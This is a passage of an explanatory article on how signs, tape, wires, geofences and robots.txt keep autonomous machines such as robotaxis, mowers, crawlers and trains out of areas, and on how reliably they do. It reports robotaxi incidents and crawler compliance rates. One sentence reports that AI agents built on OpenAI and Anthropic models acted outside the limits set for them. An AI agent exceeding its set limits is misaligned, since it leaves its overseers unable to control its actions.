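# Boundary markers for autonomous machines: how signs, cones, wires and geofences keep them out, and how reliably

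## What a boundary marker is and how it stops a machine

People often need to keep autonomous machines, such as robot lawn mowers and driverless taxis, out of places that no wall closes off. A wire or a piece of tape can mark the boundary, though neither could physically stop the machine. A robot mower turns around at a wire buried along the edge of its lawn, and a driverless taxi should stop at police tape across a street, as a human driver would.

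According to the manual for Husqvarna's Automower 435X AWD, a robotic lawnmower, the charging station sends a signal along the boundary wire. When the mower gets close to the wire, its sensors detect the signal and it changes direction. The front of the mower always passes the wire by a set distance before it turns, so the wire has to lie some way inside the edge that the mower must not cross.

On 20 November 2026 a car belonging to Waymo, a Californian operator of driverless taxis, ended up on the wrong side of police tape in Phoenix, Arizona. Christiansen (2026), in *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, reported that remote support staff then guided it out of the blocked intersection. Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of how it got there. The police say the car drove through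 the tape and got stuck. Waymo says the car was standing at a right turn while an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the bumper of a patrol car. According to Waymo, the tape then came off the bumper and fell to the road, and the car inched forward until the officer stepped in front of it and signalled. The police account implies a fault in Waymo's software, whereas on Waymo's account at least part of the remedy is to fasten the tape more securely.

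### Markers and barriers

A boundary marker is anything outside a machine that signals it not to enter or leave an area but cannot physically stop it. A barrier, such as a wall or a steel bollard, stops the machine whatever its software does. A traffic cone is solid, but it counts as a marker because a car can push it aside.

Firefighters' reports obtained by Mission Local, a local news site, describe two driverless cars run by Cruise rolling through warning tape and into fallen overhead wires in San Francisco in March 2023. The cars kept going until the wires, tangled in the equipment on their roofs, pulled tight and held them. The tape was a marker and failed to stop the cars, which stopped only because the wires happened to act as a barrier.

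Police sometimes have to turn a marker into a barrier on the spot. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, by Hogan, describes a "traffic break", in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to keep traffic behind them. The weaving is only a signal. When a Waymo tried to get past such a break near San Francisco on 6 November 2026, several officers put their vehicles in its way, and it then stayed back, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The car's own collision avoidance probably stopped it, but by then the police vehicles would have physically blocked it anyway.

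Markers come in three kinds, which differ in what the machine needs in order to use them.

A machine-made marker, such as the mower's wire, is one that engineers design for a machine's sensor. *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2019) mentions two more that are sold for household robots: magnetic strips on the floor and beacons that emit an infrared beam. Such a marker usually has a single meaning, so the machine has little to interpret.

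A human marker is one designed for people, such as a cone, a strip of tape, a sign or an officer's raised hand. People interpret these markers using what they know about police, roadworks and accidents, and a machine needs some substitute for that knowledge.

A geofence is a boundary given as coordinates, which the machine compares with its own estimated position. Owners of the Husqvarna mower can draw "stay-out zones" on a virtual map of the lawn in a phone app, and nothing on the grass shows where they are. A geofence still counts as a marker because it comes from outside the machine and exerts no force. Its particular weakness is localisation error, the difference between the machine's actual and estimated positions. An error of half a metre in effect shifts the boundary by half a metre.

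### The six links

An encounter is one occasion when a machine approaches an active boundary. For the marker to keep the machine out, it has to be in place and visible, and the machine has to sense it, interpret it, rank it above competing goals, remember it for as long as it applies, and obey it in time. If any of these conditions isn't met, the marker alone won't stop the machine.

A marker can stop a machine only if it is in place, and in some of the best-known cases it was not. In late November 2025 a Waymo carried a passenger through an armed police standoff in Los Angeles. According to Waymo's account in ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025), the car came to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an open area with other traffic. The police confirmed to ABC Audio (2025) that officers blocked off traffic only afterwards.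 There was no marker to keep the car out of the area it entered, though a cautious human driver might have taken the first blocked street as a warning.

A machine senses a marker when its instruments pick up a usable signal from it. A driverless taxi's instruments are cameras, radar and lidar. A lidar fires pulses of laser light and times their reflections. An echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object about 30 metres away, and many thousands of echoes together make a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. The picture has gaps because the beams are spaced apart. Rows of beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a level strip of tape 7.5 centimetres wide can sit between two of them. A camera records much finer detail, as well as colour and lettering, but it needs light and does not measure distance directly.

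Interpretation turns the trace into a rule. A camera classifier does much of this. Engineers train this program on many labelled pictures until it can assign part of a new image to a category and give a score, such as "cone, 0.93". The software must also work out which side of the cone is closed and whether the closure applies to the vehicle's lane. Gestures are harder to interpret than cones. In KJZZ's radio interview *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins described a Waymo that came very close to a highway patrol officer and failed to detect some of the officer's hand motions. Hogan reported that on 20 November, the day of the Phoenix incident, Waymo recalled its taxis for a software update, citing trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic.

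Once a machine has read a marker correctly, its planner, the software that compares possible paths and picks one, must weigh the boundary alongside safety, traffic rules and progress towards the destination. The planner can treat the boundary as a ban or as a penalty added to any path that crosses it. Sprute and colleagues use a ban. Their robot's map is a grid of cells, each free, occupied or unknown, and they mark every cell in the forbidden area as 100% occupied, so the planner steers around it as it would around a wall. They also suggest that a value of 75% could one day mean "avoid unless necessary", which would make the boundary a penalty. If entering the area then added 50 points to a path and the detour added 60, the robot would go in.

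The machine also has to keep a boundary in memory when it cannot detect it. A street stays closed when a van hides the sign or the tape sags to the ground. Permanent features cause less trouble because the taxis carry a map of them. Waymo (2017) described how its staff build detailed three-dimensional maps of a place before any car drives there, but such a map cannot include tape that an officer put up ten minutes ago. In Waymo's version of the Phoenix incident, the car stood still while the officer strung the tape and moved once the tape had fallen. Waymo's statement leaves open whether the software had registered the tape. If it had, the car failed to retain a boundary that a human onlooker would have remembered.

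The last stage is motion control, the software and hardware that turn the chosen path into steering and braking. A correct decision can still come too late, so every boundary needs a margin, the distance before it at which the machine must start reacting to stop in time. At 70 miles per hour a car covers almost 16 metres in half a second, while a machine at walking pace covers about 70 centimetres. Hawkins made the same point about remote staff. They can advise when a car's software cannot decide what to do on a city street, but their connection may be too slow for a freeway.

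When a machine fails to stop at a marker, bystanders see only the outcome, which looks much the same whichever step failed. In February 2023 a San Francisco police officer shouted at a Waymo to stay, then lit a flare in front of it, but the car kept inching towards a fire hose that was already carrying water. Only the operator's logs, not the body-camera footage described by Mission Local, could show whether the car missed the flare, detected it but classified it as harmless, or recognised it but gave it too little weight.

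### What the chain adds up to

Suppose each of the six links holds in 99% of encounters and the failures are independent, meaning that trouble at one link makes trouble at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all six hold is then

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941

or about 94%. Roughly one encounter in 17 goes wrong, although every single part looks excellent. To get the whole chain to 99%, each link would have to hold about 99.83% of the time. One poor link spoils the rest: with five at 99% and one at 90%, the total is 86%.

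These figures are illustrative, and nobody can check them against real taxis using public records. A CNN analysis in June 2026, summarised in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including entering crime scenes and closed roads. Waymo answered that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. Both claims can be true, because most rides never come near a temporary boundary. An uneventful ride is therefore weak evidence about markers, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from the incidents without also counting how often taxis encounter a marker.

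Independence is the weaker assumption, because darkness, rain and glare make a marker harder both to see and to recognise, and rain also lengthens the braking distance. When failures cluster like this, the chain can be much less reliable in bad conditions even though its average is no worse. Suppose nine encounters in ten take place in good conditions, where each link holds 99.9% of the time, and one in ten in bad conditions, where each holds 91%. Each link still averages 99%, and the whole chain holds 95% of the time, slightly more than if failures were independent. But in the bad conditions, such as when someone is taping off a crash on a wet night, the chain holds only 57% of the time.

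Failures are also correlated across machines in a fleet, because they share software. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars drove into the same freeway construction zone in California on 5 November 2026. If each car had an independent 6% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be about one in 5,000, but if all three respond to the same layout in the same way, it is close to 6%. Failures are correlated over time too. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 taxis in June over missed ramp closures and construction zones, and the state regulator noted that the November incidents came after corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

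Adding more of the same marker improves safety less than it seems to. A second strip of tape helps if the first one falls down, but not if the machine's classifier cannot recognise tape.

### Two ways to be wrong

A crossing is an encounter in which the machine passes the boundary without permission. A false stop is a stop or detour made for a boundary that is not there or does not apply. A designer can nearly always reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other.

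If a car stops only when its classifier's score for "tape" exceeds 0.9, it will drive through tape that is faded or twisted. With a threshold of 0.3, it will stop for more of that tape, but also for ribbons, shadows and garden hoses. Real closures are rare, so these false stops can outnumber the correct ones. If a taxi passes 1,000 open junctions for every closed one, and its software mistakes 1% of the open ones for closed, it will make ten false stops for each real boundary it meets.

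How many false stops are tolerable depends on where the machine stops. According to the Husqvarna manual, metal in the ground can disturb the signal from a mower's boundary wire, and the mower may then stop. This is fail-safe because losing the signal stops the machine, which only leaves some grass uncut. Stopping is not a harmless default for a driverless taxi. One San Francisco firefighter told Mission Local that driverless cars react to flashing lights and sirens by stopping in the middle of the road. In April 2023 a Cruise car stopped just behind a fire truck and would not move, and the crew had to interrupt their work to deal with it. The report does not establish why the car stopped, but a firefighter told the Cruise employee on the car's radio that the delay could have been a matter of life and death if someone had needed rescuing by that truck.

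## Deciding whether a marker is enough or a barrier is needed

Anyone can put up a marker in minutes, while a barrier takes money and time and gets in people's way. Whether the barrier is worth it depends on whether the maker built the machine to obey this kind of marker, how bad a crossing would be, and how often machines will reach the boundary. If the machine ignores the marker, the marker's other qualities don't matter. If the machine obeys it most of the time, the harm from a crossing and the number of encounters together determine whether that is reliable enough.

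### Did the maker build the machine to obey this marker?

The best measurements of how reliably markers work come from the web, where site owners have used the same marker, a text file called robots.txt, to direct other people's machines since 1994. The file sits at the top level of a website and lists which parts automated visitors, called crawlers or bots, may fetch. Crawlers collect pages for search engines and, more recently, for training AI models. A compliant crawler downloads the file first, finds the rules under its own name and skips every address that a "disallow" line covers.

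A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, has been the internet standard for the file since 2022. The standard only requests that crawlers honour the rules, and states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". An owner who needs to control access should use a real security measure, such as a password check. It also warns that the file is public, so a line forbidding a private folder reveals where the folder is.

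The standard is only partly fail-safe. If a server error prevents a crawler from fetching the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. If the server reports that the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch everything. An owner who accidentally deletes the file therefore opens the site even to crawlers that follow the standard.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) logged visits to 36 of their university's websites over 40 days in early 2025, including visits by 130 bots that gave their names. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt rules every two weeks. Average compliance was 62% when the rules told bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, 31% when the rules confined most bots to a single section, and 26% when the rules closed the whole site to most bots.

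Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules, but their own data make this less clear. Many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the rule required it, so much of the 62% compliance with the wait was not a response to the rule. Only six of the most common bots complied with the wait significantly more often once the rule was in place, while twelve did so for the full ban (although one of the twelve still complied only about 1% of the time). The averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests. A bot that obeys a full ban fetches the rules and leaves, whereas one that ignores it may fetch thousands of pages, so the 26% compliance with the ban is closer to a share of traffic than a share of bots. Traffic may be the right measure for an owner whose server is struggling, but the 26% figure does not show that three in four bots ignore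 the ban.

Individual bots differed enormously:

| Bot | Operator | Promises to obey | 30-second wait | Single section | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| BrightEdge | BrightEdge | Yes | 100% | 28.4% | 0% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
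| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

An operator's promise is some evidence that its bot will obey, but Applebot and BrightEdge show that such promises can be very unreliable. They were more reliable in a smaller test that Kim and colleagues describe, where the six AI bots whose operators had promised to respect the file did so, and the seventh, Bytespider, whose operator had made no promise, did not. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found that major AI crawlers generally respect the file. These findings are consistent with each other if large companies' crawlers mostly obey and much of the disobedience comes from less prominent ones. Headless browsers, ordinary browsers that a program runs without a screen, often conceal who operates them, and they complied with the full ban about 1% of the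 time.

Some of the disobedient bots never read the marker. In the full-ban test, 15 of 47 bots did not fetch robots.txt. Others may have been impostors, because a bot can give any name. Kim and colleagues found requests from suspicious network origins under 18 well-known names, but usually only a few per name (33 of 9,103 for Google's main crawler), so impostors explain only part of the disobedience. The university had already filtered out some suspected impostors, so other sites may get more of them.

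These rates describe the crawlers of early 2025, and an operator can change a crawler's behaviour overnight. Even if every crawler obeyed, owners could not always block one use of their site without losing another. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a rule meant to keep a site out of AI training can also remove it from search results.

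The protective emblems of the laws of war depend on the same kind of cooperation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) recalls the century-old rule that hospitals and ambulances bear a red cross on a white ground. The emblem shows that the law already protects them. The people who choose targets must respect it, but it cannot stop a shell. If they hand part of that choice to an autonomous machine, the emblem protects a hospital only if someone has built the machine to recognise the emblem and not attack.

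The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem to mark the computers and networks of hospitals and aid organisations. Like the painted cross, it would add no new legal protection and replace no security measures, according to SecurityBrief Asia. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the robots.txt standard, requires that attackers can check that an emblem is genuine, that someone is accountable for it, and that attackers can make the check without revealing themselves. Otherwise, attackers would have a reason not to look for emblems, because looking could give away their plans.

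A working group has since taken up the task. Under the charter the IETF announced, emblems would be published through the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and the technical specification would come last, after the requirements and an overall design. ICRC (2026) reported that the project had a charter and a requirements document by January 2026. Its second phase began in Geneva on 9 July, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). A finished standard would specify how to read the emblem, but each military or hacking group would still decide whether its software checks for one.

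Written limits may also not be enough to constrain software agents. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents built on their language models had acted outside the limits set for them.

Anyone planning to rely on a marker should first ask the machine's operator which markers it detects, how it responds to them, and whether a software update could change either. Drone makers, for example, have removed hard limits that they once built in. If the operator is unknown, as with most web crawlers, or hostile, as in war, it is safest to assume that the marker will fail.

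### How bad would a crossing be?

A mower that crosses into a flower bed ruins some flowers. A taxi that crosses into a fire scene may run over a hose that firefighters depend on. Workplace safety specialists have a standard way of matching the safeguard to the harm, the hierarchy of controls. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, gives five levels, from most to least effective:

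1. Elimination removes the hazard.
2. Substitution replaces it with something safer.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people.
4. Administrative controls change how people work.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a helmet, shields the individual worker.

Barriers are engineering controls, and most markers are administrative controls, which rank lower. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists guardrails, machine guards and interlocks as engineering controls, and warnings as administrative. An interlock is a device that, for instance, cuts a machine's power when someone opens its guard. The University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls* also classes signs, alarms and labels as administrative, and advises stronger controls as the risk rises. For fork trucks, the University of Texas at Austin's *Hierarchy of Controls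 Worksheet* ranks barriers between trucks and pedestrians above warning lights on the trucks.

The hierarchy also includes options besides tape and bollards. Someone worried about small children near a mower can run it while they are at school, which eliminates the encounter. Using a slower or lighter machine instead is a form of substitution.

But the ranking was designed for human workers and doesn't apply unchanged to machines. CDC prefers the upper levels because they work without much human interaction. A tired worker can overlook a sign, but a robot mower doesn't get tired, and if it stops whenever it loses the signal from its boundary wire, the wire works more like an interlock than a sign. A marker designed for machines, with a fail-safe response, therefore deserves a higher place than a poster on a workshop wall. Police tape in front of a driverless taxi doesn't, because the taxi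 still has to interpret the tape and the officer can't inspect the software that does so.

For machines with severe hazards, engineers quantify the safeguard's reliability. ISO 13849-1 is an international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, such as stopping the machine when someone steps into a light beam. It defines five performance levels, each with a permitted range of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, a manufacturer's guide, and the last column converts them for one machine that runs all year.

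| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | On average, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The current edition, ISO (2023), renamed the measure of failure without changing it technically, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

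The performance level a machine's safety function needs depends on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. According to kyawminthu20's online summary, *ISO 13849-1:2023*, the function needs level e if the injury is irreversible, exposure is frequent and escape is scarcely possible. If the injury would heal but the other conditions are the same, level c is enough. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* notes that the 2023 edition changed how designers assess the possibility of escape.

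A failure every thousand years sounds like never, but it is a rate for a single machine. Take a fleet of 3,900 vehicles, about as many as Waymo recalled in June 2026, and suppose they run around the clock. Together they accumulate some 34 million hours a year. At level d the fleet would have between 3 and 34 dangerous failures a year. (The standard covers machinery rather than road vehicles, but the arithmetic is the same.)

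The levels fit some markers much better than others. A designer can estimate how often a sensor for a buried wire or a light beam will break, but a camera classifier can mistake police tape for a ribbon even when every component is working. According to the DGUV guide, the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. Someone who needs level d or e for a boundary of cones and tape therefore can't look up how to reach it in the standard, and should plan on a barrier.

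### How often will machines test the boundary?

Suppose machines approach a boundary 1,000 times a day and its owner can tolerate one crossing a year. The permitted failure rate is

1 ÷ (1,000 × 365) = 1 ÷ 365,000 ≈ 0.0000027

or about 2.7 failures per million encounters.

The earlier chain of six links, each 99% reliable, would let through about 59 machines a day. Meeting the target would require each link to fail no more than about once in 2.2 million encounters. Proving that a marker is this reliable takes more trials than most owners could run.

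Even then, one crossing a year is an average. If crossings occur independently at exactly that rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. An owner who wants a 95% chance of no crossings in a year needs a failure rate of about 0.14 per million, roughly twenty times lower.

A marker doesn't need to be as reliable where machines encounter it less often. With ten encounters a day and the same tolerance of one crossing a year, it may fail once in 3,650 encounters. If a crossing does so little harm that ten a year are acceptable, it may fail once in 365. An unchanged marker may stop being enough if traffic grows. If an operator triples its fleet and encounters triple too, so will crossings.

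The number of encounters also matters when reading the performance levels, which are given in failures per hour. At 1,000 encounters a day, a machine arrives every 86 seconds on average. If the marker fails (for example, a wire breaks without stopping the machines) and nobody notices for an hour, about 42 machines can cross. One such failure a year could therefore mean about 42 crossings a year, so finding the fault quickly can matter as much as preventing it.

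With a barrier behind the marker, the owner can meet the target even though neither safeguard comes close to 2.7 failures per million encounters by itself. If the marker fails once in 1,000 encounters, 365 machines a year get past it at the busy boundary, and the barrier has to stop all but one of them. This only works if the two fail for different reasons, as when heavy rain stops a camera from detecting the marker but doesn't weaken a steel bollard.

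### Why not build a barrier everywhere?

The most obvious advantage of markers is cost. CDC says engineering controls can cost more up front than administrative ones, although they tend to cost less in the long run. A warehouse aisle that will be off limits for ten years can justify a gate, but not a street that will be closed for forty minutes after a crash, where the police couldn't install one in time anyway.

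Markers are also easy to move. When a fire spreads, an officer can shift the tape down the street in a minute. People can get past markers too. Firefighters duck under tape, and residents leave their homes. A driver can nudge a cone aside to let an ambulance through, while a bollard that stops a robotaxi would also stop the ambulance.

A barrier that gets in the way gives people a reason to defeat it. The DGUV guide notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise this motivation. *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a strategy paper from Britain's Office of Rail and Road, describes a related problem on railways. Signalling equipment is designed to halt trains when it fails, and staff then get traffic moving again through special procedures that depend on good communication and have few engineered safeguards. The regulator calls this inherently less reliable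 and wants to avoid it as far as possible. Similarly, a barrier that stops machines too often may lead people to use workarounds that are more dangerous than relying on a marker.

### Red signals and automatic brakes

British railways relied on a marker to stop trains with human drivers. A red signal tells the driver to stop but exerts no force on the train. Railway staff call passing one without permission a "signal passed at danger". This was rare, because drivers train for years to stop at red, but it could be catastrophic. At Southall in 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Two years later another train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, and 31 people died, as RailStaff's *Risk from trains passing red signals has been cut by 90%* (2017) recounts.

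The railway had already considered automatic train protection, which supervises a train's speed throughout the journey and brakes if the driver fails to, but rejected a network-wide version as unaffordable. After the crashes, a public inquiry recommended a cheaper stopgap, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), and 1999 regulations required it at the riskier locations. TPWS has a speed sensor on the approach to the signal and a stop device at the signal. According to Hansard (2003), the record of Britain's parliament, it brakes a train that is going too fast at the sensor or passes the stop device when the signal is red, even if the driver has already begun to brake. TPWS counts as a barrier because it acts whatever the driver decides. The London Underground had a cruder barrier, a trackside device that strikes a lever on the train and sets off its brakes.

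The risk fell steeply, but estimates differ on how much of the fall was due to TPWS. ORR's strategy paper credits TPWS with removing about 85% of the mainline risk from passed signals. An older ORR page, *Signals passed at danger*, gives a fall of around 80% between March 2001 and September 2006 and attributes it to TPWS together with other changes, such as the withdrawal of old carriages. By March 2013 the risk had fallen to about 60% of its 2006 level, a total reduction of 88% since 2001. *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, gives only 60% for TPWS, but that figure also covers speeding and collisions with buffer stops. The 80% fall is the safest figure to use, provided it is not all credited to TPWS.

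Trains passed red signals 288 times in 2023/24 and 306 times the following year, according to RSSB's annual safety report. ORR says train protection reduces the danger of these overruns but doesn't prevent them. Most of the trains stop within the overlap, a clear stretch of track, usually 183 metres long, between the signal and the first point where a collision could happen. When the signal fails as a marker, the track layout and automatic brakes usually prevent harm.

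TPWS does not make every signal overrun harmless. Some signals don't have it, and some drivers have reset the equipment after it stopped them and carried on without permission. On trains with older versions, a damaged antenna can disable the protection without warning the driver, so the system is not fully fail-safe. Every version also depends on the train's grip on the rails. ORR stated in July 2025 that no mainline passenger or worker had died because of a passed signal since the 1999 regulations took effect. That may no longer be true, because RSSB recorded a passenger's death in a train accident in 2024/25, and it names slippery rails as a factor in the signal overruns behind two recent collisions, one of them at Talerddig in Wales in October 2024.

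Better driving is unlikely to remove the remaining risk from trains passing red signals. RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger* reports that the decline in risk has levelled off over the last 10 to 15 years, and RSSB's *Ensuring a safe and reliable service* concludes that human performance has reached its limit in reducing it. The railway plans to move to full automatic protection, but this will take at least 30 years and is not yet fully funded. Meanwhile TPWS, which was meant to last until 2009, covers about 40% of the network. Engineers put it mainly where an overrun could cause a collision, such as at junctions, and many other signals still have only the red light.

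## Writing the rule and calculating the margin

A red railway signal means stop. Train drivers learn the rest of the rule in training, such as who may authorise them to pass the signal and what to do if the lamp is out. For an autonomous machine, someone has to write down the whole rule and calculate how far before the boundary the machine must start to react.

### What the rule has to state

A complete boundary rule covers seven points. The right-hand column fills them in for an imaginary fire.

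| Point | Example |
|---|---|
| Area and height | Elm Street from 4th to 6th Avenue, including the pavements, up to 120 metres above the ground |
| Machines | All driverless vehicles and drones except the fire department's own |
| Time | From 14:10 until release, with a reminder to the officer in charge every hour |
| Who may lift it | The officer in charge or the dispatch centre |
| What outranks it | Avoiding a person, then a direct instruction from a firefighter or police officer |
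| If the signal is lost | Treat the area as still closed |
| If already inside | Stop, call the remote operator and leave by the route the crew indicates |

The rule must define the area precisely enough for software to check whether a position falls inside it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* asks drone operators to give the volume they will fly in as a centre point with a radius, or as a polygon, together with its vertical extent. California is less strict about emergency geofencing messages, which police, firefighters and dispatchers can use to order driverless vehicles out of an area. The statute, as published by FindLaw, lets a message use a street address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary description. This is convenient for an officer on the phone, but someone at the company then has to decide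 how many metres of each street "the corner of Elm and 5th" covers.

The rule should also specify which part of the machine must cross the boundary for it to count as entering. In *fARfetch* (2026), a study in which 13 people directed a robot through augmented reality, the robot counted as having entered a hazard area as soon as any part of it crossed a square of stakes and caution tape. Software often stores a robot's position as a single point at its centre, so the front of a one-metre-long robot heading straight for the tape reaches it when the stored position is still half a metre away.

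Published data on drone zones already include some of the other points. European Union law requires member states to publish each zone's period of validity in a common digital format, as EUROCAE's *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024) explains. The Swiss format in geo.admin.ch's *UASGeographicalZone V1* can also identify the authority a drone's operator must contact for permission to enter.

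California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars, changed its proposed rule on how an emergency closure ends. The draft kept driverless vehicles out until the agency that had closed the area authorised them to return, as the marked-up text shows (California DMV, 2026). Under the adopted wording, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the closure lasts for a period that an official sets at the start and may extend. Commenters had objected that the draft went beyond the statute, and the DMV accepted the objection in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

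Under the draft, a street would have stayed closed until an official reopened it, so forgetting to do so would have left robotaxis making needless detours. The adopted rule lets them back in while the building is still burning if an official is too busy to extend the closure. An earlier version of the bill behind the statute required officials to tell the manufacturer as soon as practicable that the emergency was over, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. When nobody can predict how long a hazard will last, it is safer to keep the area closed until an official reopens it, and regular reminders reduce the risk that the official will forget.

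The ranking matters when instructions conflict. Suppose a firefighter waves a taxi through the tape to clear the way for an engine. The taxi stays and blocks the engine if the closure outranks every gesture, but if any gesture outranks the closure, a passer-by can wave the taxi into the fire scene.

If the machine loses contact with whatever broadcasts the boundary, it should keep to the last boundary it received. If it loses track of its own position, it can't check which side of the boundary it is on. A ground vehicle should then normally stop, while a drone needs a landing procedure that works without knowing its position.

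### Stopping or leaving

Police often close a street while traffic is still in it, so a vehicle can be inside a closed area without having done anything wrong. It can then stop at once or leave by the shortest safe path.

Stopping is the usual default. When a trip cannot or should not continue, California's rules provide for a "minimal risk condition", which the state's DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping is nearly always right for a warehouse vehicle moving at walking pace near people, and it is also right for a machine whose sensors can't establish that any route out is clear.

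Stopping is dangerous when the vehicle is in the hazard or blocking the people dealing with it. A taxi should not stop on a level crossing or across the entrance to a fire station. According to the California State Assembly, another California bill would have required companies to move a driverless vehicle obstructing a traffic lane, junction, emergency route or fire hydrant as soon as possible and within five minutes, which is still a long delay for a fire engine.

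Leaving is dangerous when the way out crosses hoses, fallen wires or injured people. The closure message may contain only an outline of the area, and the shortest way out can run right past the fire. A car with overhead wires caught in its roof equipment, like the two Cruise cars in San Francisco, could drag the wires down the street if it tried to leave.

A robot already inside a forbidden area may also be unable to plan a way out. The household robot of Sprute and colleagues marks every forbidden cell of the map as occupied. With such a map, some planners find no path from inside the area because they treat the robot as standing in a wall. The rule for getting out therefore has to be separate from the rule against going in. One solution is to let a machine already inside cross forbidden cells, with a penalty for each, while still treating hoses and people as absolute obstacles.

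California's statute allows for both responses. The company must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and its remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. On a city street, the car should usually stop, then leave once someone at the scene indicates a route. On a level crossing or in the path of a fire engine, it should get clear without waiting for instructions.

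Drones have more options. *Contingency Volume and Flight Risk Buffer Explained*, by Dronedesk, which sells flight-planning software, lists holding position, returning along a known route and landing at a site chosen in advance. A drone with rotors can hover for as long as its battery lasts. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its "stop" has to mean circling or landing.

### The rule in temporal logic

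Ordinary sentences are often vague about timing. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about facts that change over time, and a program can check a machine's log against such a statement. The rules in this section need only a few symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬p | p is false |
| p ∧ q | p and q are both true |
| p ∨ q | at least one of p and q is true |
| p → q | if p is true, q is true |
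| G p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| F≤n p | p is true at some moment within the next n seconds |
| p W q | p stays true until q becomes true, or for ever if q never does |

"Never inside a closed zone" becomes

G ¬(inside ∧ closed)

In words, at no moment is the machine inside while the zone is closed. This works for a permanent boundary such as the edge of a lawn. But if police close a street around a taxi, the taxi breaks the rule at once, however well it behaves. Two formulas deal with this better:

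G ((closed ∧ ¬inside) → (¬inside W ¬closed))

G ((closed ∧ inside) → F≤180 (¬inside ∨ ¬closed))

The first formula requires a machine outside a closed zone to stay outside until the zone opens. The second gives a machine that is already inside three minutes to leave, unless the zone opens sooner. Three minutes is only an example, and the second formula has to be dropped if the crew wants the taxi to stay where it is.

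"Once told to stop, do not move until released" becomes

G (stop → (¬moving W released))

Temporal logic also has a stronger "until", usually written U, which requires the release to happen eventually. W fits here because the machine can't make anyone release it. Checking the formula requires memory, since the order still applies after the officer lowers her hand or walks away.

As written, though, no moving vehicle could comply, because it would have to be stationary at the very moment of the order. A car at motorway speed might need eight seconds:

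G (stop → F≤8 (¬moving W released))

"Released" needs a definition too. If two officers have each stopped the car and one waves it on, this formula allows the car to go. To prevent that, the designer can write a separate rule for each officer, so that only the officer who gave an order, or a superior, can lift that order.

The notation also exposes a misreading of the California law. The trade magazine article CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that manufacturers must ensure their fleets exit a closed area within two minutes. As a formula, that would be

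G (message → F≤120 ¬inside)

The statute gives the manufacturer two minutes to issue the direction to its fleet:

G (message → F≤120 directed)

It sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave the area. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 1.6 kilometres in two minutes, so a taxi could drive into a fire scene before the company's deadline for passing on the message. The crew still needs tape, cones or a parked engine for those first minutes.

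### Deriving the margin

A machine that starts braking at the boundary will cross it. The margin has to cover three distances.

The first is the localisation error, e. If the machine detects a marker directly, e is instead the error in its measured distance to the marker.

The second is the distance the machine covers before its brakes take effect, which is v × t for speed v and reaction time t.

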